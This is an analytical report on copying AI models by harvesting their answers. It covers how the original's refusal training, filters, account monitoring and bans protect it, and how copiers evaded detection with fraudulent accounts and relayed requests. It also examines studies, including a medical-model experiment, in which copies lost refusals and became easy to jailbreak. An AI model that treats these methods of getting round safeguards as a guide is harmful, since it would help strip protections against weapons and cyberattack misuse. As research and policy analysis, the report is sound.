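# Copies of AI models extracted by querying: how safety training is lost or removed, and the misuse risk

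## What an extracted copy is, and what protects the original

Most of the strongest AI models run only on their developers' servers. Customers send questions and receive only the answers. The model itself, a large file of numbers (the *weights*) set by training, stays with the developer. Model extraction is a way to imitate the model without having its weights. Someone asks it a great many questions, keeps the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones, all without the developer's permission. The deployed model is the *original*, the imitation is the *copy*, the person or organisation that makes it is the *copier*, and the collected questions and answers are the *harvest*.

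Computer scientists first treated extraction as a problem of property, privacy and security. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave several reasons to copy a model: to avoid paying for each query, to learn something about private training data, or to evade a spam or malware detector. They studied models that sort things into categories, such as credit-scoring models. Unlike those, a copy of a present-day language model might be able to explain how to break into a computer network.

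That newer worry has a plain statement in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale extraction. Anthropic builds safeguards to stop people from using its models to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it wrote that models built through illicit extraction are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping rivals away from Claude's answers, and the announcement came with no measurements of how often any copy refuses a harmful request. So the claim needs testing against other evidence. It breaks into four premises:

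1. Querying the original yields a capable copy.
2. The copy lacks the original's refusals, or its holder can remove them cheaply.
3. Nobody can police the copy once it exists.
4. The copy therefore adds to the risk of misuse.

The following sections test these premises in turn. The fourth does not follow from the other three, because a copy could be capable, willing and beyond anyone's supervision and still change very little if an equally capable model is already free to download. The fourth premise therefore concerns *marginal risk*, which the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The first premise also needs more care than it usually gets, because the risk of misuse depends on ability in the dangerous fields, and a copy that writes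 excellent software may be mediocre at virology.

### The definition

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Write M for the original and x for a question, so that M(x) is the original's answer to x. The copier asks N questions and collects the harvest D, a set of pairs:

D = {(x₁, M(x₁)), (x₂, M(x₂)), …, (x_N, M(x_N))}

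The copy, M′, is the model whose own answers come closest to the collected ones on average:

M′ = the m in H that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(m(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), with the sum running over i = 1, …, N

Here m stands for any candidate model and H for the whole range of candidates that the copier could end up with. L is the *loss*, a number that measures how far the candidate's answer to a question lies from the original's answer to the same question. For language models it is usually small when the candidate assigns a high probability to the words that the original produced. Training consists of adjusting the candidate's weights, a little at a time, so that the average loss falls. (Zhao and colleagues write a sum where the formula above has an average. Since N is fixed, the same model minimises both.)

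N cannot grow without limit, because queries cost money and attract attention. *Let Them Steal* (2026) models this limit as a game between a challenger, who operates the original, and an adversary, who can make a fixed number of queries. The adversary uses the answers to train a copy, which the challenger then compares with the original on a reserved set of questions. In this game, a query helps the adversary only if the answer provides information the adversary did not already have. A thousand answers about ordinary arithmetic would barely help an adversary whose model can already do arithmetic.

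A copier could train a model from scratch on the outputs collected from the original, but copiers usually fine-tune an existing *starting model* instead. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, which changes its existing weights. The starting model is usually an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The copy's abilities then come from both the starting model's earlier training and the collected outputs, and testing the copy alone cannot show how much each contributed.

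The formula has no separate term for safety, so a refusal is just another value of M(x). If the collected data includes harmful requests and the original's refusals, training pushes the copy towards refusing. If the copier asked only about programming, the formula doesn't train the copy either to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them. Its response to one will depend on the starting model and on any side effects of the training.

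How closely a copy matches the original depends on which inputs are used to compare them. Tramèr and colleagues measured both test error, the share of inputs on which the two models disagree when the inputs resemble those the original was trained for, and uniform error, the same share when the inputs are drawn evenly from everything the model could receive. Researchers can compute both for a credit-scoring model. Nobody knows how to draw evenly from all possible questions to a language model, so the scores reported for copies of language models are in effect test errors on a chosen set of questions. A copy may agree with the original on nearly all of a mathematics exam and disagree completely on requests that the exam didn't include.

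With simple models, extraction can go much further than imitation. A logistic regression, a standard formula that turns d measurements into a probability, has d + 1 unknown numbers, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that d + 1 precise answers are generally enough to solve for them. Using models they had placed in their own accounts as targets, they reproduced one on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on another service, BigML, with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

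Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery of the weights impractical for large language models, which have billions of them. A copy of a language model instead reproduces the original's behaviour with different weights, and often a different architecture. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, still defines model extraction more narrowly than Zhao and colleagues do, as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters.

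### Weight theft, jailbreaking, permitted distillation and shadow models

A thief who breaks into the developer's systems and takes the weights file has the original model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said this file is probably several terabytes for today's leading models, which makes it hard but possible to steal. She told the committee that learning from a model's outputs cannot capture the whole model, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own. Stolen weights retain all of the original's abilities and whatever tendency to refuse the developer trained into them, while a model trained on the original's outputs acquires only as much of either as those outputs convey.

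*Jailbreaking* means writing a prompt that gets the original model to produce an answer it should have refused. The original runs on the provider's servers, so the provider may notice, fix the weakness and close the account. Extraction does not require any harmful answers. According to Anthropic, each request a copier sends can look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on the same request across coordinated accounts reveal the copying.

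Extraction is usually done by *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs. Most distillation is legitimate. Toner cites Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Flash series, and academic researchers, who routinely distil commercial models and whom the companies largely tolerate as long as the result does not compete with them. The three American companies that complained of extraction in early 2026 said the copiers were training competing products in breach of the terms of service. The training method is the same with or without permission, and permission has no effect on what the trained model can do. For misuse, extraction differs from permitted distillation because the original's developer has no say in how the copier trains, tests or releases the result.

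Papers on extraction sometimes call the copy a *shadow model*, a term with an older, different use in privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested whether they could tell if a particular record, such as one patient's hospital stay, had been part of a model's training data. They could not look inside the target model, so they trained several imitations of it on their own data. Because they knew which records each imitation had been trained on, they could train another model to distinguish answers about those records from answers about other records, and then apply it to the target. On retail purchase data, the method reached a median accuracy of 94% against models built with Google's service and 74% against models built with Amazon's. Shadow models of this kind are used to study the target, rather than for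 their own answers, so they have little to do with the misuse argument.

### How the original is protected

The second premise is about refusals and the third about policing because the original's safety depends on several different things, and developers have been adding to them. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) records that three leading developers applied enhanced safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

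The innermost layer is *refusal training*. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at that stage it has no settled habit of refusing requests. The developer then trains it on examples of good replies. In a common further step, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model towards answers that score well. The good reply to a dangerous request is a refusal. The results of this training are stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Refusal training is imperfect even in the original model. The International AI Safety Report mentions a crowd-sourcing project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Further training can also undo it. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and lists it among the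 things that anyone able to modify a model's weights can do.

The provider places *safety filters* around the model, separate programs that check requests or answers and block the harmful ones. Much can depend on these filters. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. When a filter on Fable 5 flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking tasks, with the filters set to block outright, Fable 5 made no progress. But Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,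 describes the same arrangement.

The shared weights likely still produce some refusals. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, which it defines to include cooperating with a user's misuse, in an automated assessment. In the hacking tests, nobody tried to evade the filters. But in the fields that worry the company most, it clearly did not think refusal training was enough for a general release.

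A copier sees only what the whole service returns, so M in the formula stands for the model together with its filters. When a filter on Fable 5 passes a question to Opus 4.8, the copier collects Opus 4.8's answer. Anthropic also deliberately sends the weaker model any requests that its filters flag as part of an extraction attempt, which can lower the quality of the answers a copier collects. The copier never gets the filter program itself, but a copy of the model can serve as a stand-in for studying the original's filters. NIST notes that extraction is often a step toward other attacks.

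Providers rely on *account monitoring* to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. With the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to models of that class, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Toner describes the leading companies' success against misuse as mixed, and points out that many measures that would tighten control would also flag legitimate customers.

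The outermost layer of protection is the *ban*. The provider closes an offender's account, which cuts off access because the model runs on machines the offender doesn't control. Bans can be evaded, however, and Anthropic found that copiers replaced banned accounts with new ones.

Of the original's protections, only refusal training is part of the model itself. Filters, monitoring and bans belong to the service around it, and they work because every query must pass through the provider's computers. The copy has none of these, so the copier no longer has to get past them. The copy may still refuse some requests, either because it learned to from the original's answers or because its starting model already did, but the copier can change the weights that produce this behavior. If the copier publishes those weights, the copy becomes an open-weight model, and according to the International AI Safety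 Report, weights cannot be recalled once released.

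## How much of the original's ability a copy acquires

A copy's ability depends on the starting model, the outputs harvested from the original, and any further training the copier does. Much of this further training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer with a strong starting model and good reinforcement learning might come close to the original with a small harvest, while an amateur who starts with a weak model might stay far behind even with a huge one. Being a copy is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree differs from skill to skill.

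*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models trained to summarise and classify text, used a simple measure of that degree:

share of the gap closed = (C − S) / (O − S)

Here C is the copy's score on some test, S is the starting model's score before it saw the harvest, and O is the original's score. A share of 0% means the training left the score unchanged, and 100% means the copy matches the original. For one copy's summaries, the share ranged from 12% on faithfulness to the source text up to 92% on length. The share becomes unstable when the starting model already scores about as well as the original, so it should be read alongside the raw scores.

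### Imitating answers

In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

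On tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the same copies did no better than their starting models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model also used one 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most ChatGPT output did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The copies also almost always wrote in an authoritative tone. One copy's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

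A narrow harvest did much better than the broad one, which was more than ten times larger. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 and the larger starting model scored 20. Training that model on the broad harvest lowered its score to 15, while training it on about 6,000 questions and answers of the same kind as the test raised it to 27. By the formula, the share of the gap closed was 64% for the narrow harvest and −45% for the broad one, meaning the gap widened.

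Gudibande and colleagues explained this by arguing that a language model learns most of what it knows from the enormous body of text in its first training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to bring that knowledge out. In their tests, starting with a bigger model helped far more than collecting more answers. They thought that matching ChatGPT across the board from a weak starting model would take a set of answers closer in size to the original training data, and doubted that anyone would find it worthwhile. They noted that they had tried only fairly simple ways of collecting and using the answers.

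### Learning from reasoning traces

The next generation of models, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, writes a *reasoning trace*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. For hard problems, traces are more useful to copiers than answers alone because they also contain the intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts, which a copy can learn to produce.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a small number of reasoning traces can be enough to improve a model substantially. They collected traces from one of Google's Gemini models and used 1,000 of them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini. Its score also rose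 from 84.0% to 93.0% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, and from 49.0% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

On AIME, the copy closed 90% of the gap and solved one fewer problem than the original. Part of that gain came from a separate technique that made the copy reason for longer before answering. Without it, the copy scored 50.0% and closed 70% of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues have no Gemini scores for the other two tests. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 collected solutions correct, so the copy seems to have learned how to work through problems more than it memorized correct answers.

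A developer that owns the original can run a better-controlled comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes models that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples produced with R1, a case of permitted distillation. DeepSeek also trained a starting model of the same family and size as one of these through a long course of reinforcement learning, without R1's outputs.

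| Test (% correct) | Starting model | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's outputs | R1 itself | Share of gap closed by R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The shares are rough because they use Muennighoff and colleagues' starting scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a close relative of the model DeepSeek started from. They suggest that a copy acquires more of the original's skill in mathematics than in science. That would fit Gudibande and colleagues' explanation, since science questions depend more on knowing facts, but three tests are too few to establish it.

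The size of the starting model strongly affects how much ability a copy acquires. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model had 1.5 billion weights, and testing it on mathematics alone would have badly overstated its ability. It scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, well above the 9.3% of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it scored only 33.8%, against GPT-4o's 49.9%.

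*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides evidence, for a model with 7 billion weights, that training on traces can add new abilities rather than only bring out those the starting model already has. The study let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, which gives a sense of what a model could solve with luck. By this measure, the model trained on R1's traces did consistently better than its starting model, while reinforcement learning alone did not take models beyond what their starting model could solve.

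Traces from more recent originals also help, but more on some tests than others. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights was trained on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and answers without traces raised it only to 3.43%. The near-zero starting score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. On the harder MATH problems, training on questions and answers alone gave 11.25%, and training on traces gave between 12% and 16%. Summaries of the traces also helped, but less than full traces.

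*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation improved the model in most of the cases tested, but on some tasks at least one distilled model performed worse than before distillation. Using a stronger original did not reliably fix this.

The first premise, that a copy acquires the original's ability, has held since 2025 for mathematics and largely for programming, provided the starting model is strong. It is weaker for skills that rest on specialised knowledge. The copiers who matter most, though, are large laboratories, which collect far more of the original's outputs than most academic studies do.

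### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further activity by seven laboratories and gave total counts for five of them. In the table, *agentic* work means tasks a model carries out over many steps, usually with software tools.

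| Disclosed | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | What it targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| February | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
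| September | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| September | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | reasoning traces |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | reasoning traces, grading and cleaning of training data, cyber skills |
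| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | conversations and coding sessions from its own users |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot averaged about 250,000 if its total covers all of May, June and July. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had ever measured.

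The copiers concentrated on what Claude did best and adjusted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got realistic questions by passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then kept the exchanges for training, and Moonshot presented Claude's replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period.

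These are counts of traffic, only part of which became material for a copy to imitate. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its internal software and research on model design, and some of its accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic is the only source for the figures, though it says it has high confidence in attributing the campaigns to the laboratories.

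### The joint advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They judged that distillation is "not merely a supplement" to the companies' development strategy but the core of it.

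The agencies' list of distilled models conflicts with their dates. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they correctly date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. None of these can have contributed to the R1 released in January. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list preceded it. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but they don't mention any, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give.

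The advisory also doesn't match Anthropic's report of the same month. The agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving models of that class, and the attempt on Fable it describes was made by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but these mismatches are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which original contributed to which copy.

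The main finding, that the campaigns happened and were very large, still holds because Anthropic's figures support it independently. The agencies' use of the word "core" is less well supported. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a laboratory could collect a huge number of answers and gain little from them, and the agencies give no measurement of how much the answers added to any model.

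### The dispute over distillation's share in Chinese progress

Much of the evidence on how capable a copy can become comes from the argument over a separate question, how much Chinese laboratories owe to extraction. Anthropic said in February that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, which is a much milder claim than the agencies'.

In her April 2026 Senate testimony, Toner said distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. She considered several other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. She also said that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays. She could consider only the campaigns disclosed by February. Anthropic later reported a campaign by Alibaba that was about nine times as large as the three February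 campaigns combined.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, converted the February exchange counts into tokens. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion, nearly all collected by MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of comparable material, so the total was large enough to improve a model meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, however, would have a negligible effect.

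Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor. He wrote that fitting another model's outputs into one's own training is a research problem, and that researchers have often seen it make a model unexpectedly worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he wrote that distillation is a key step in the training that first gives a model its habits of reasoning, before reinforcement learning builds on them.

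The September figures weaken part of his argument. DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about eighty times the amount he had called negligible. At his rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's campaign would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, which begins to approach the scale that Gudibande and colleagues thought might not be worth collecting for anyone. The amount of useful text is probably much smaller, because in agentic work each exchange tends to repeat most of the previous one. His point about reinforcement learning still stands, because it doesn't depend on how much text is collected.

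The White House took a middle position in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, saying that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost (quoted in Defense One, 2026). A day later, Lebovic (2026) offered a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. Zhipu's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of ten unpublished security flaws, which Zhipu could not have trained its model on. The newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM 5.1, and Lebovic cautioned that the test covers only some of a model's abilities.

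If the allegation is right, GLM 5.1 shows that a copy can surpass the original. It also weakens the claim that Chinese progress comes mainly from extraction. Imitating Opus 4.6 can hardly explain why GLM 5.1 does better than Opus 4.6, so the extra ability must come from somewhere else, such as the starting model, Zhipu's own reinforcement learning or a different original. Lebovic reports a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May onwards came too late to have contributed to that model, although Alibaba may have collected others earlier.

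Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work make much the same case in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. They said distillation was one factor in the narrowing gap, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials defended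 distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

DeepSeek offered a small piece of evidence that its method does not depend on the starting model having already absorbed other models' reasoning. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed, and the resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. This shows that a laboratory can train a model to reason without an American model's traces, but not that R1, a different and far larger model, was made without them.

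Some of the confusion comes from the word "distillation", which also covers developers training on the outputs of their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu all do this. For DeepSeek-V4, for example, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist in each field and then distilled them all into one model. A Chinese technical report that mentions distillation may therefore have nothing to do with extraction. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who call for sanctions against the laboratories, describe the amount of ability transferred as "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

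### A measurement that would settle it

Researchers could measure the harvest's contribution directly by training the same starting model twice, with the same computing power and reinforcement learning. One version would get the harvest, and the other would get the best substitute the copier could make without the original, such as outputs from its own specialist models. If S is the starting model's score, C the first version's and C₀ the second's, the harvest added C − C₀, and its share of the total improvement over the starting model is (C − C₀) / (C − S). The tests used for scoring would have to be private, like Lebovic's, and include fields the harvest didn't cover.

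The closest published comparisons disagree on how much better a model performs when trained on a larger model's outputs than when trained with reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares two cases. DeepSeek's model trained on R1's outputs averaged 71.55 across the tests, while its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.45. For the French developer Mistral, the equivalent scores were 60.71 and 58.91. The advantage was therefore 13 points at DeepSeek and less than 2 at Mistral. Both developers used outputs from their own larger models, so neither result measures how much a developer that already has good reinforcement learning would gain from training on Claude's outputs.

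Anthropic wrote in its September report that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also wrote that better reasoning carries over to fields the collected exchanges barely cover, which is the opposite of what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 for imitation of plain answers. It published no scores for either claim. Anthropic could, on its own, show how capable a copy can become by naming the starting model and plotting the copy's score against the number of exchanges for each field. Working out how much of Chinese progress came from extraction would also require the Chinese laboratories' training records.

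## Whether refusals pass from the original to the copy

A copy can lack the original's refusals even if nobody removes them, because a harvest of ordinary questions contains few refusals to learn from.

Training may push a copy only weakly towards refusing, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a copier collects 100,000 answers about programming, and the original refused 20 of the questions because they touched on hacking. Two possible copies match the other 99,980 answers equally well. One also refuses the 20 questions, while the other answers them, which raises its loss on each by 5. Averaged over all 100,000 answers, its loss is higher by only 20 × 5 / 100,000 = 0.001. A copier who wants working code may well delete the 20 refusals as useless, and then the two copies have the same loss.

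Even when refusals pass to the copy, it can give more harmful answers than the original because it lacks the provider's filters. Suppose that out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the provider's filter blocks 900 and the original model refuses 90 of the remaining 100. Users receive 10 harmful answers. A copy with the same 90% refusal rate but no filter would give about 100.

A copy's refusals can come from its starting model, the outputs collected from the original, or safety training added by the copy's developer. Developers don't always add this training. DeepSeek put R1 through safety training on 106,000 labelled prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that DeepSeek documented no such training for the smaller models it distilled from R1.

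### Censorship in R1 and its distilled models

Those smaller models allow a clear test of whether refusals pass to a copy. R1 often refuses questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, or recites an official position. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored in this way, leaving out any that three other models flagged as harmful. They then put the same questions to the six models DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them.

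Political questions, such as those about Taiwan, are a better test of whether refusals passed from R1 to a distilled model than requests for help with a weapon. Most other models answer these political questions, so if a distilled model censored one, the censorship probably came from R1. A refusal to help with a weapon could just as easily have come from the Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek started with.

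Naseh and colleagues also tested training data that does include censored answers. They took the 1,000 reasoning examples that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for s1, added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. With 30 such answers, the model censored its replies to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, and with ten that all used the same refusal sentence, it censored 98.5%. Its mathematics and science scores were largely unaffected, but the censorship spread to other political subjects.

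In the experiment, refusals made up about 1% of the training examples but still established a strong habit of refusing. A model can therefore learn to refuse even when failing to do so would raise its average loss only slightly. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect depends on the number of refusals or on their share of the examples, so the result is hard to apply to a copy trained on millions of exchanges.

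Gudibande and colleagues had earlier found similar evidence in copies of ChatGPT that learned its style but not its knowledge. The copies became less toxic as they trained on more of its conversations, because they learned to abstain as ChatGPT did. Users had posted those conversations, which presumably included some refusals. However, the test measured toxic language and did not cover requests for dangerous help.

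Some developers collect another model's safe answers on purpose, with uneven results:

- In *SafeSteer* (2026), a model learned safer behaviour from another that refused nearly everything, yet did not start refusing harmless requests itself.
- *ThinkSafe* (2026) used safety data from a small Qwen model to improve a distilled R1 model's safety score by 14.3 percentage points. Data passed in the other direction cost the Qwen model 22.6 points in reasoning.
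- *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found a gap in safety between the models that supplied the training data and those that learned from it. Larger or more capable suppliers did not reliably narrow it.
- *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training three open-weight models on a commercial model's refusals of about 28,000 jailbreak prompts. As the title says, this made safety worse.

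A harvest with refusals in it can therefore pass them on, but even a harvest made up of refusals may fail to.

### The medical-model experiment

The most direct test of how a copy responds to dangerous requests comes from medicine. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied Meditron-7B, a medical language model with 7 billion weights, using only the answers it returned. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical collections and trained LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 25,000 of the answers. They put the cost at about $12.

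They then gave all three models 50 hand-written requests for harmful medical help, on subjects such as self-harm, drug misuse and bioterrorism. Another model, LLaMA Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. For a larger test, they had a language model generate 5,000 harmful prompts.

| Measure | Starting model | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 50 hand-written prompts | 46% | 66% | 86% |
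| Unsafe answers, 5,000 generated prompts | 48% | 49% | 65% |
| Failure to refuse, 50 hand-written prompts | 78% | 14% | 94% |

An automated search for jailbreaks also succeeded against the copy in all 100 cases. Jahan and Sun concluded that copying reliably transfers medical skill but not safety.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only fifty prompts. The copy and the original received different verdicts on ten of them and, judging by the totals, the copy gave the unsafe answer on all ten. If the two models were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 500 experiments. The 5,000 generated prompts add less evidence than 5,000 independent prompts would, because they are rewordings of a much smaller set.

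The original's weak safety is a more serious problem. It gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the hand-written prompts, more than the starting model did, and on the larger set the two had nearly the same rate of unsafe answers, so the copy had little safety to inherit. The copy's answers received the same verdict as the original's on 40 of the 50 prompts, and the same verdict as the starting model's on only 28. The copy may therefore have partly taken on the original's permissiveness, but that would not explain why it ended up less safe than both.

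The original's scores are hard to reconcile. If it failed to refuse only 14% of the 50 prompts, it refused 43 of them. But LLaMA Guard labelled 33 of its answers unsafe, so at least 26 of the refusals must also have been labelled unsafe. Either the original often refused and then gave harmful information anyway, or at least one of the measures is wrong.

It is also doubtful that the copy learned much from the original. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the copy's answers scored 0.42 against the original's, lower than the untrained starting model's 0.50. A second measure put the copy slightly ahead, 0.35 to 0.32. In their discussion, Jahan and Sun cite a score of 0.54 as evidence that the copy resembles the original, but their table gives that figure for the similarity between the copy and its starting model.

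Another of their findings rests on an arithmetic error. They report that 64.4% of the copy's unsafe answers contained dangerous specialist advice, against 47.5% of the original's. But the 1,736 they list as the copy's total of unsafe answers is the number of its safe answers, and they made the same mistake for the original. With the correct totals, the shares are about 52% for the copy and 50% for the original.

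The largest gap in Jahan and Sun's study is the lack of a control. Every version of the copy was trained on the original's answers, including the follow-up versions, which were unsafe on 76% of prompts after training on 5,000 answers and on 86% after 10,000. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals whoever wrote the text, so to show that copying was responsible, the study needed to train the same starting model on the same questions with answers from another source, such as the reference answers that come with many medical question sets. Jahan and Sun also describe the starting model as untuned, and it refused only 22% of the prompts, so it may have had little refusal training to lose. The medical answers may mainly have taught it to respond fully to medical questions, including harmful ones.

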